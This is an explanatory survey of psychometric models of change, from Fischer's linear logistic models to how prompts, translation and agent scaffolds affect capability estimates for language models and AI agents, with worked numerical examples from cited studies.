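*The subject must not have changed between the two sets of observations.* Otherwise a change in the subject, such as the fall in cemiplimab clearance during treatment, could look like an effect of the protocol. Returning to the old protocol afterwards can reveal such a change, as in the example of the drug that speeds up its own removal. If that is impossible, a control group kept on the old protocol shows how much subjects change on average without the new one.

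*The subject's own data, not the population average, must determine the estimate.* Otherwise, shrinkage can hide a real difference between protocols, as in the example of the regimen that lowered every patient's clearance by 20%. One test is to change the population average in the model and re-estimate the subject's parameter. If raising the average by 1 raises the estimate by 0.75, the subject's data have only a quarter of the weight in the estimate.

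### Fischer's models of change

The Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer developed models that make the protocol an explicit input. They build on the *linear logistic test model* (LLTM), which is a Rasch model that splits each item's difficulty into components:

b_i = w_i1 · η_1 + w_i2 · η_2 + …

The analyst chooses the weights w beforehand and estimates the η values from the responses. In *Extended Rasch Modeling*, Mair, Hatzinger and Maier trace the model to Scheiblechner, who in 1972 explained the difficulty of logic problems by the operations they require, such as negation. Each η is then the difficulty of one operation. Baghaei and Kubinger note that a component can also stand for something outside the problem, such as the item's format or its position in the test.

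Fischer used the same equation to describe change. If a pupil answers the same item twice, the model treats it as two *virtual items*, which may differ in difficulty. In the table below, pupils take a two-item test twice, and some have 10 hours of tutoring in between. Each row is a virtual item, and the columns contain the weights, which together form the *design matrix*.

| Virtual item | Item 1 | Item 2 | Second sitting | Hours of tutoring |
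|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, first sitting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 2, first sitting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1, second sitting, no tutoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2, second sitting, no tutoring | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 1, second sitting, tutoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Item 2, second sitting, tutoring | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

*Measuring Change* (Rusch and Hatzinger, 2011) models the change in a person's position on an item as the dose of each treatment multiplied by its effect, plus a trend that would have occurred without treatment. The model also allows treatments to strengthen or weaken one another's effects.

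The estimates come from pupils who solve an item at only one of the two sittings. As with two items in the Rasch model, the pupil's ability cancels. If 60 untutored pupils solve the item only at the second sitting and 40 only at the first, the item has become easier for them by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. If the numbers among tutored pupils are 69 and 31, it has become easier for them by about 0.8. Ten hours of tutoring therefore account for a difference of 0.4, or 0.04 an hour. Adding a new row with a 5 in the last column gives a prediction that five hours would make the item easier by 0.6 in total, even though nobody in the study had five hours.

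This prediction assumes that each hour has the same effect, which cannot be tested with only two doses, 0 and 10 hours. The method also leaves out everyone who solved the item at both sittings or at neither, which may be most of the sample, and it fails if all the changes are in one direction.

Because ability cancels separately for each item, the items do not all have to measure the same ability. For example, a pupil may be strong in algebra and weak in geometry. Fischer calls this version the *linear logistic model with relaxed assumptions* (LLRA) in *Linear Logistic Models for Change* (1995).

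The remaining assumptions are still demanding. Rusch and Hatzinger list three: a treatment has the same effect on everyone in a group, all items discriminate equally, and changes are independent of one another. The first rules out any interaction between subjects and protocols within a group. Ponocny (2002), in *On the Applicability of some IRT Models for Repeated Measurement Designs*, provides a test for each kind of violation and applies the tests to two data sets.

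There is also a theoretical argument for adding the effects together. Fischer (1987), in *Applying the Principles of Specific Objectivity and of Generalizability to the Measurement of Change*, proves that parameters must be additive if comparisons are to meet Rasch's requirement of specific objectivity, which is that they not depend on the particular subjects or items. The proof assumes that such comparisons are possible, so data are still needed to determine whether tutoring helps every pupil equally.

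Psychologists have used the LLTM to study features of a test such as item position and response format. In an adaptive test, people meet the same item at different positions, so position effects would make comparisons of ability unfair. Kubinger, Reif and Yanagida (2011), in *Branched adaptive testing with a Rasch model calibrated test*, used the LLTM to look for such effects in an intelligence test. Hohensinn and Kubinger used it to compare response formats. They cite earlier studies in which items were clearly harder when people had to write an answer, or find two correct options out of five, than when they chose one correct option.

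If a format changes every item's difficulty by the same amount, an analyst can predict how hard an item will be in a format it hasn't been tested in. Forty items in three formats make 120 virtual items, but the model needs only 42 parameters, one for each item and one for each of two formats relative to the third.

### The cost of flexibility

An analyst could instead give each of the 120 virtual items its own difficulty. That model would fit the responses at least as well, since it includes the simpler one as a special case. But it could not predict an item's difficulty in a format where nobody had answered it, because it would not link the same item's difficulties across formats.

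The LLRA can become equally flexible if the trend and the treatment effects are allowed to differ for every item, group and sitting. With 40 right-or-wrong items, three groups and four sittings, it then has 360 parameters, by the count in *Package 'eRm'*, the manual for software that fits these models. Rusch and Hatzinger describe starting with such a model and simplifying it, for example by requiring a treatment to have the same effect on all items. If the trend is also the same for all items, nine parameters are enough. The analyst can compare the versions with a likelihood-ratio test.

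Even the simpler model cannot predict results for a new protocol if every protocol has a separate parameter. If a test has time limits of 20 and 30 minutes, and the longer limit raises everyone's log-odds of success by 0.5, a model with one parameter for each limit describes both results perfectly but has no parameter for 40 minutes. Generalizability theory would treat the limits as random draws from a universe of limits, so it could give an average and a range for a new limit, but these would be the same for 40 minutes as for 25.

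To make a specific prediction, the analyst has to use the number of minutes as an input and assume how the log-odds change with it. If every extra minute adds the same amount, 40 minutes should raise the log-odds by 1.0 compared with 20. If the gain depends on the logarithm of the time, the rise should be 0.85. Both curves fit the results for 20 and 30 minutes exactly, so measures of fit cannot distinguish them. If a new group of pupils given 40 minutes shows a rise of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.05, the result is consistent with the logarithmic curve but not with the straight line.

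## Capability estimates of language models under different prompts and languages

A tester can put the same question to a language model in thousands of forms. The *prompt*, which is all the text the model receives, may label the answer options with letters or digits, list them in a different order, or begin with worked examples. A benchmark score often comes from only one of these forms.

Researchers began using item response models in this field before they had closely studied the effect of prompts. In 2016 John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu used one to build a test for language software, and estimated the difficulty of its items from people's answers. In 2019 they used the answers of many trained models instead. Other researchers then applied the method to leaderboards and used it to shorten long benchmarks.

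Capability estimates can be very stable when every model takes the test in the same way. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models on MMLU's 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They split the models at random into two groups of 500, and the question difficulties estimated from the two groups correlated at 0.992. However, the 1,000 models represented only 50 combinations of family and size, so each group contained close relatives of models in the other. The correlation also does not show whether the difficulties would be the same with another prompt.

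In 2023, Sclar and others reported that subtle changes in prompt formatting shifted the scores of several open models by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks, though that was the extreme case and the models are now old. They also found that the scores of different formats correlated only weakly between models, so how well a format worked for one model did not reliably predict how well it would work for another.

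*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) proposed distinguishing prompts that change a model's average score from those, such as paraphrases, that may only add random variation. It suggested borrowing methods for differential item functioning (DIF), but did not determine which prompts have which effect.

### Prompts as groups

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) takes questions from existing benchmarks and varies several features of the prompt together, including the wording of the instruction, the separators, the labels and order of the answer options, and the worked examples. This produces thousands of versions of each question. Changing the features together matters because a separator might be harmless with lettered options but confusing with numbered ones. Habba and colleagues argue that models' sensitivity to such arbitrary choices casts doubt on the usual practice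 of testing with a single prompt.

A 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, uses these data to extend the study of measurement invariance to prompts. Its method, PrismEval, treats each prompt configuration as a group, just as a conventional differential item functioning analysis treats speakers of one language as a group. This is difficult because there can be thousands of groups and because a prompt can change both the difficulty of the questions and the capability of the model. For example, moving the right option to the end of the list may make one question harder and another easier, depending on which wrong options now come first, while adding worked examples may help a model on every question.

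A simplified model of this kind is

log-odds of success = θ + f − b − u

Here θ is the model's capability under a reference prompt, and b is the question's usual difficulty. The term f is the sum of the effects of the prompt's features on that model, and u is the question's extra difficulty in this particular configuration. Suppose θ is 1 and b is 0, so the chance of success is 0.73. If numbered options lower the model's log-odds by 0.5, and the configuration makes this question harder by 0.3, the chance falls to 0.55.

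PrismEval treats the extra difficulties as *random item effects*, assuming that they come from a common distribution instead of estimating each one freely, because there can be many difficulties and few answers for each. For example, 10 wordings, 8 separators, 6 kinds of label and 6 orders of the options make 2,880 configurations, so 100 questions would have almost 288,000 extra difficulties. If five models each answered every version once, only five answers would give direct information about each difficulty. The features need only 26 parameters per model and, as in the linear logistic test model, can be used to predict results for untried combinations.

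If the random effects average zero, any shift shared by all the questions is assigned to f, but this assignment is only a convention. The data can show, however, whether a feature affects one model more than another and whether a particular question differs from the rest.

The dissertation applies PrismEval to five open-weight models and 6,005 configurations from DOVE. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were systematically more sensitive than others. Only a few tasks had difficulty shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. In simulations, PrismEval recovered the true parameters when there were enough configurations.

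If a prompt affects most questions similarly, an evaluator could correct for it by measuring its effect on a sample of them. The evaluator would have to do this separately for each model, because the models differ in sensitivity. The estimation method penalises complexity, which may suppress small shifts and so undercount the affected tasks. Five models are also too few to show how sensitivity varies among language models in general.

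PromptEval, a method from 2024, deals with a narrower problem. It takes one language model at a time and, in its simplest form, gives each prompt template its own parameter:

log-odds of success = θ_t − b_i

In this version of the Rasch model, prompt template t takes the place of the pupil, and question i has difficulty b_i as usual. One study applied the method to 15 open language models on MMLU with 100 templates. Testing every template on all 14,042 questions would require 1.4 million answers from each language model, but the method has only about 14,000 parameters, so a sample of those answers is enough to estimate how each template would score. An evaluator can then report the whole spread of scores or find the best template.

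PromptEval needs fewer evaluations because it assumes that a template shifts every question by the same amount, which rules out DIF between templates. In this form, it also can't predict the score of a new template or show which of the template's features matter. PrismEval is better suited to explaining a prompt's effect, and PromptEval to measuring how much a particular model's score varies using few evaluations.

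### Whether the scoring is at fault

A model may give the correct answer under every prompt but in a form that the scoring software does not recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They suspected two common scoring methods. One looks for an exact string of text and misses correct answers that are worded differently. The other, log-likelihood scoring, picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, scores varied much less between prompts and the ranking of models became more consistent.

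An invented example shows how scoring errors can look like a change in capability. A model answers 80% of questions correctly under both prompts A and B. The scoring software marks 98% of those right answers correct under A but only 70% under B, where the model tends to write full sentences, so the model scores 78% and 56%. If the software misses right answers at the same rates for a weaker model that answers 40% correctly, that model scores 39% and 28%. The stronger model loses 22 points and the weaker one 11, so an analyst would find that the prompt affects the models differently, although neither model's knowledge has changed.

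Evaluators can check whether a difference between prompts is due to the scoring by rescoring the saved answers with a better method, without running the models again. Any difference that disappears was due to the scoring. This works for written answers but not for log-likelihood scores, which leave no text to rescore.

However, a judge model introduces its own errors. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* reports a test in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 undergraduate essays from three British universities. The researchers varied how specific the marking criteria were, how they calibrated the model and what scoring strategy it followed, with three versions of each, making 27 conditions per model. The marks depended substantially on the prompt, and the pattern differed greatly between models. These results show that current models can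 still be sensitive to prompts when the task has no single right answer. They don't refute Hua and colleagues, because marking an essay calls for more judgement than checking whether two short answers mean the same thing.

*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) also finds a real effect, reporting that altering prompts reveals a systematic bias in measured performance, even for GPT-4.1. A systematic bias is more serious than random variation because averaging over many questions doesn't remove it. One of the study's remedies is a clustered bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers. The clustered version keeps all variants of a question together, because ten paraphrases of one question provide less information than ten separate questions.

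Poor scoring can create large differences between prompts and probably inflated the differences in some early reports, but studies have not shown that better scoring removes them for every task and model.

Variation between prompts makes the usual error margins too narrow. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that rephrasing the prompt, changing the judge model or changing the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) can reverse a ranking, yet standard confidence intervals ignore these choices. The intervals also become less reliable as the number of questions grows. Suppose a model's true score averages 50% over all reasonable prompts, with a standard deviation of 3 points between prompts. With one prompt and 1,000 questions, the usual 95% interval extends 3.1 points in each direction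 and contains the average over prompts about 64% of the time. With 10,000 questions, it extends only 1 point and contains that average about 25% of the time, because the extra questions only make the estimate for that one prompt more precise.

Messing also warns that developers can exploit this variation. In the same example, a company that tried 20 prompts and reported the best score would gain 5 or 6 points on average without improving its model.

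### The same questions in other languages

Translating a test changes the protocol more than changing a separator does. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested the same 102 models in 11 languages on MGSM, with 250 mathematics problems per language, and the same 103 models in seven languages on Global MMLU, with 400 questions per language. They fitted item response models to each language separately. One version added a guessing parameter, the chance that even a very weak language model answers correctly.

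The languages were compared using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the items rank in the same order in every language and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Item parameter | W on MGSM | W on Global MMLU, by subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

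The value of 0.54 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.50 between pairs of languages. The correlation for item difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. An item that is hard in one language is therefore only moderately likely to be hard in another.

Discrimination hardly transferred between languages, with an average correlation of 0.10 on MGSM. The difficulty of estimating discrimination only partly explains this, because the correlation was 0.61 when Dhar and colleagues split the models in half and compared the estimates within a single language. An evaluator who weights Swahili questions by their English discriminations would mostly be using information that does not apply.

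Dhar and colleagues then looked for DIF relative to English. To put each language's item difficulties on the same scale as English, they used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. On MGSM, an average of 48% of the remaining items showed significant DIF, from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the average was 32%, but Swahili reached 69%. The average absolute shift in difficulty was 1.14 log-odds on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU.

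Some of the estimated shift is sampling error. If half of 102 models solve an item in each language, the estimated shift would have a standard error of nearly 0.3 and an average size of about 0.2 even if nothing had changed. For an item that nearly all the models solve, the average size could be 0.5 or more. This may be why Global MMLU has larger average shifts but fewer significant ones. But sampling error of this size cannot explain an average shift of 1.14.

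The choice of anchors is a weaker point, because items can keep the same rank while their difficulty changes. The DIF results therefore show only how much translation changes items relative to the anchors, not its total effect.

Difficulty rankings can also be misleading about which subjects are stable. Dhar and colleagues recommend treating STEM questions as more stable, partly because difficulty rankings agreed better in science subjects. Yet on Global MMLU, STEM had the highest rate of DIF (45%) and humanities had the lowest (24%). Both can be true because items that differ widely in difficulty can shift a lot and still keep nearly the same order.

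Model rankings held up better across languages than question difficulties did. Dhar and colleagues used difficulties estimated in one language to choose half the questions, then compared models' scores on those questions in another language with their scores on the full test. For models not used to estimate the difficulties, the typical rank correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. But on MGSM, a random half of the questions gives about as high a correlation when the language stays the same. A broad set of questions can rank models correctly even when many of the difficulty estimates are wrong.

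All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation might affect larger models less. Both benchmarks were also originally in English, and results could differ for questions first written in other languages.

### Assuming that difficulty survives translation

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models have better access to local knowledge, such as a country's laws and customs, in the local language or in English. The paper uses an item response model that excludes DIF between languages by assuming that a question is equally difficult in every language. It therefore treats any change in a language model's success rate between languages as a change in ability.

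Zhang and colleagues compared about 80 models in English and 13 other languages. On questions that require no local knowledge, the models' estimated ability was lower in the local language by 0.79 on average, and no model did better in the local language than in English. They interpret this as weaker proficiency in the local language. On questions about the local culture, the models did better on average in Chinese (by 0.48) and French (by 0.42) than in English, but worse in most other languages. They define the *knowledge gap* as the local-language advantage on the cultural questions minus that on the questions requiring no local knowledge. It favoured the local language in 98% of cases.

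The subtraction removes any effect of language that is the same for both kinds of question. But the two kinds of question came from different sources. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local language, whereas the cultural questions were written in the local language and translated into English. Suppose that being a translation makes any question harder by t. Let p be the difference in proficiency between the local language and English, and k the true advantage of the local language on cultural questions. Then

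gap on general questions = p − t

gap on cultural questions = p + k + t

knowledge gap = k + 2t

The effect of translation, t, doubles instead of cancelling. The average knowledge gap across the 13 languages was about 0.75, so a t of 0.375 would produce it even if k were zero. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions and kept only the good ones, which makes a large t less likely. But even an accurate translation may turn the name of a local dish into a spelling that a model has rarely seen. Assuming equal difficulty means attributing any resulting errors to the model losing access to its knowledge, when the question may instead have become harder.

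Dhar and colleagues' results also conflict with that assumption. They found DIF on about a third of the items in Global MMLU, from which Zhang and colleagues drew their general questions. The average gap over many questions could still be sound if the shifts go in both directions and roughly cancel, but it would be less reliable for the smaller sets of cultural questions in some languages.

Comparisons between models are less vulnerable to translation effects, because all the models answered the same translated questions and any effect common to them cancels out. Zhang and colleagues found that the knowledge gap on Chinese questions was 0.70 larger for six models built in China than for other models. The difference was 0.60 for two models from the United Arab Emirates on Arabic and 0.30 for three French models on French. These results suggest that regional training improves access to local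 knowledge through the local language, although the numbers of models are very small.

Zhang and colleagues report that four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually answered cultural questions better in the local language. They took these models' answers from generated text but used log-likelihood scoring for the open-weight models. Since the scoring method can change how much prompts seem to matter, the contrast between the two groups may partly reflect scoring rather than ability.

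The assumption also affects what developers should do. Zhang and colleagues suggest more language training to bring out hidden knowledge, but if the cause is a faulty translation, the remedy is to correct the question. Dhar and colleagues think their item-by-item shifts can be fixed by retranslating or removing the affected items.

### Items for people and items for chatbots

Evaluators could compare a chatbot with students using item difficulties already estimated from the students' answers, but only if the items behave the same way for people and machines. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested this in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 students had taken and a 40-item university entrance test with more than 4,800 respondents. They gave both tests 20 times to each of six chatbots,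 an older and a newer version of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Logistic regression flagged 10 items on each test. Some of the differences in the chemistry results were very large:

| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | 37% | 80% |
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

The chatbots would score far above the average student on a test of items 16, 17 and 19, and far below on a test of items 6, 15 and 22. If item difficulties were estimated from students, a chatbot's estimated ability would therefore depend heavily on which items the evaluator chose.

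Two chemistry experts examined the flagged items. The chatbots did relatively well on items where following a fixed procedure was enough and on items involving a common student misconception, such as thinking that a metal's change in mass can be judged without considering the whole experiment. They did relatively badly on diagrams that left out part of what they represented, on subtle wording and on some long calculations. The experts knew which group each item favoured, so their explanations are hypotheses that need testing on new items.

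To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times. Logistic regression then flagged no items on the entrance test, but on the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three items that correlated poorly with the rest. One of the three was also among the 10 flagged for chatbots. The Mantel-Haenszel method gave many more false alarms.

This check doesn't address the design's greatest weakness, which is that 20 runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students. The 120 sets of answers therefore contain far less information than answers from 120 independent subjects would, and a mistake peculiar to a single model can look like a difference between people and chatbots. Some of the questions may also have been in the newer models' training data. Each chatbot received the whole test as a PDF with a request for a list of final answers,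 so poor results on diagrams could partly reflect how well it reads PDFs.

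## Capability estimates of AI agents under different scaffolds and compute budgets

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands and checking the results. A scaffold affects every step, whereas a prompt mainly affects what the language model reads at the start.

### What a scaffold decides

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, break a scaffold down into three procedures. At step t, the state s_t consists of everything that has accumulated so far, including the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. One procedure, C, builds the text that the model will see. The model then chooses an action a_t with probabilities π, which depend only on that text. A second procedure, U, carries out the action and updates the state, and a third, T, decides when to stop:

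c_t = C(s_t)

a_t ~ π(a | c_t)

s_(t+1) = U(s_t, a_t)

stop when T(s_t) = 1

The model supplies only π, which chooses each action, while the scaffold controls the rest of the agent, including how it handles a long history. Suppose an agent has to appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment, and finds the policy number at step 5. By step 100, the history is too long for the model to read at once. One scaffold deletes the oldest part, another asks the model to summarise it, and a third ends the run. The same model might complete the appeal under the second scaffold and fail under the other two.

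An agent's score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Similarly, the apparent clearance (CL/F) of a drug taken by mouth reflects both how quickly the body removes the drug and how much of it is absorbed. Researchers can separate those two by giving the drug intravenously, but evaluators can't measure an agent's model separately in the same way, because a model needs some scaffold to act on files or websites.

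*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of how much a scaffold can affect an agent's score. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can solve problems in real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, made by the model's developer. Under the standard scaffold, the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often matters at least as much as the choice between models of similar capability. They want evaluators either to use one disclosed scaffold for every model or to test every model under several. The paper's striking examples can show that large scaffold effects exist, but not how common they are.

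### Ranking systems and ranking models

Hardy and colleagues studied the question more generally using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results run by Princeton researchers. The data consist of 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, covering web browsing, programming, science and customer service. They include 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but most combinations are missing.

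For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues modelled the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. They then calculated a generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that would persist under new conditions, for a ranking of complete systems and for a ranking of models. In the system ranking, the scaffold's effect and its interaction with the model count as real differences, but in the model ranking the interaction counts as error because it would change with another scaffold.

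The coefficients for systems ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks, and those for models from 0.148 to 0.841. A hypothetical example shows how the two can differ so much. Suppose the variances for models, scaffolds and their interaction are all 1, and using many tasks has reduced the remaining error variance to 0.1. The coefficient for systems is 3 / 3.1, or 0.97. For models tested under one scaffold, it is 1 / 2.1, or 0.48. A leaderboard can therefore rank its systems reliably and still be a poor guide to which model would do best in a different scaffold.

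Hardy and colleagues also estimated *inter-scaffold reliability*, roughly the expected correlation between models' results under two scaffolds on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but these two do not overlap. How well a capability estimate transfers between scaffolds therefore depends on the kind of task.

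Adding tasks would help little because it does not reduce the interaction between model and scaffold. Even unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models by at most 0.097, and on Online-Mind2Web they would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Using more benchmarks and scaffolds is more effective. Hardy and colleagues fitted a single equation to all nine benchmarks. The standard deviations they report imply variances of about 0.61 for models, 0.13 for the model-scaffold interaction, 0.27 for the model-benchmark interaction, and 0.30 for the three-way interaction. With unlimited tasks, these variances give approximately the following coefficients for ranking models.

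| Benchmarks | One scaffold | Four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Their own projection for a limited number of tasks is similar, with the coefficient rising from about 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark to 0.75 when the same number come from nine. They estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set of tests cost more than $47,000.

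The same analysis found that scaffolds change which tasks an agent solves, even when they barely change its total score. This effect is called differential item functioning (DIF), and its standard deviation across tasks and scaffolds was 1.03 log-odds. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a task's difficulty relative to the other tasks changes by an average of about 1.2 log-odds between two scaffolds. Dhar and colleagues found an average shift of 1.14 between mathematics problems in English and their translations, though part of that figure was sampling error. A task's estimated difficulty with one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to its difficulty with another.

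Hardy and colleagues tested whether the model effects held outside these nine benchmarks by comparing them with rankings on four other agent benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.79 for the estimated effects and 0.46 for a simple average of scores. The estimated effects had the higher correlation on all four, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and no individual difference was clearly larger than chance.

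The choice of scaffolds limits the study's conclusions. Most benchmarks had one general-purpose scaffold and one or two built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds were each used on only one benchmark. Two good general-purpose scaffolds might agree more closely than the ones tested. Hardy and colleagues also found that absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold.

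### Why estimates of the scaffold's importance differ

A larger experiment seems to contradict these results. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model with a common scaffold, Terminus-2, and with one made by the model's own company: Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's. After adjusting for differences between benchmarks, they found that the average effects of the models had a range of 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the range of 0.087 for the scaffolds.

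The choice of models explains part of the contrast. Shi and colleagues deliberately included small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano alongside some of the strongest available. They also tested twice as many models as scaffolds, which tends to widen the range across models. Eight random draws from a normal distribution have, on average, 1.4 times the range of four. Their ratio indicates that a better scaffold generally can't make up for a much weaker model, but it doesn't address the choice a buyer faces between the three strongest models.

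The ratio also describes average effects. An average effect can be zero even when a scaffold helps one model and harms another, as the oral examination did with Cleo and Ana. Three of the four scaffolds ran only with their own company's models, so the experiment could not show how Claude, for example, would have done in Codex.

An experiment that runs every model under every scaffold can measure such interactions. Wang and colleagues did this with five open-weight models and five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in total. The tasks involved clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and using hospital administration websites. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) combined ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, but ran each combination only once. The table shows how much of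 the variation in average scores comes from each source. The figures for Yao and colleagues are calculated from their published table of scores, and without repeated runs, interaction cannot be separated from chance.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 5 models | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Yao and colleagues, 10 models | 51% | 11% | 38% (with chance) | |
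| Yao and colleagues, 8 best models | 31% | 28% | 41% (with chance) | |

Without the two weakest models, the scaffold matters almost as much as the model, because the other eight models have much more similar average scores. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim about models of similar capability. However, about three-quarters of the scaffold share in the last row comes from one scaffold, Nanobot, which did worse than the rest, so the choice of model would matter more if only good scaffolds were used.

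Wang and colleagues' results are less favourable to the claim. Across their five models, changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold did in all four kinds of task. The only exception was among three of the models on the patient histories, where changing the scaffold produced 1.45 times as much variance as changing the model. All five models were open-weight and had at most 120 billion parameters, so the results do not test the claim for the strongest models.

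Capability estimates can also seem to transfer well in one study and badly in another because the studies' models differ in how widely their abilities vary. As with the generalizability coefficient, the same interaction between model and scaffold lowers the correlation more when the models are closer in ability. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.5, results measured without error under two scaffolds will correlate at 0.94 among models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 2, but at only 0.50 among leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5.

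### Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's

If the interaction were negligible, an evaluator could estimate one ability for each model and one for each scaffold, and add them to predict pairs that nobody had tested. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the Rasch model in this way:

log-odds of success = θ_model + θ_scaffold − b

where b is the task's difficulty. They used results from four benchmarks of programming and computer use. To test the predictions, they left out some pairs whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, and measured how well the equation separated the pairs' successes from their failures. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The equation scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix problems in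 Python software, and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they work in a command line.

However, a baseline that used only each task's average success rate, with no information about the agent, scored 0.852 and 0.839. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which tasks are hard. In a more direct test on 30 pairs not used to fit the equation, its predictions of ability were wrong by 0.79 in log-odds on average. If the predicted chance of success on a task was 50%, an error of that size would mean a true chance of 31% or 69%. Ge and colleagues found that testing a pair on about ten randomly chosen tasks gives an equally accurate estimate. The prediction is a useful starting point when tests are expensive, but it is not accurate enough to replace them.

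For their other check, Ge and colleagues used the many models that had taken Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold, Terminus 2. They estimated the models' abilities once from those runs alone and once from the runs with all scaffolds, using the additive equation. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974.

This is weaker evidence for additivity than it appears. Both sets of estimates used the runs with Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues also point out that the average model was tested with only about three scaffolds, including Terminus 2, so there was little opportunity to observe interactions that would contradict the equation. In a combined analysis of all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. When a scaffold has been used with only one model, its estimated ability can take whatever value fits that pair's results, so any special compatibility between the two is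 counted as part of the scaffold's ability.

Ge and colleagues also compared addition with other ways of combining model and scaffold ability. On SWE-bench Verified, addition scored 0.939, while taking the higher of the two abilities and taking the lower each scored 0.937. Scores this close are a poor basis for choosing between the rules, which have different implications for the value of a better scaffold. If a strong model has a weak scaffold, improving the scaffold a little would help under addition, do nothing if the higher ability counts, and help even more directly if the lower one does.

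The additive equation can predict well on current leaderboards, even though Hardy and colleagues found large interactions on some benchmarks, because it had to distinguish models as different as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and few combinations of model and scaffold could expose its errors. Ge and colleagues warn that model and scaffold may no longer be independent as companies train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

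### Why a scaffold suits one model and not another

Yao and colleagues found no scaffold that was best for all ten models. Goose gave the highest average score with GPT-5.6 Terra (69.6) and with GLM-5.3-Flash (69.9), but only 25.9 with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode. An evaluator who saw only the first two results would have expected Goose to suit Qwen as well. In the Qwen runs that Yao and colleagues examined, the model had trouble choosing compatible tools and sometimes recovered from an error but did not continue the work.

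Smaller differences between scaffolds may be due to chance. Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one scaffold for all the models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points in either direction, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Most of the variation in which scaffold had the highest average score therefore mattered little in practice, although a few combinations, such as Qwen with Goose, clearly failed.

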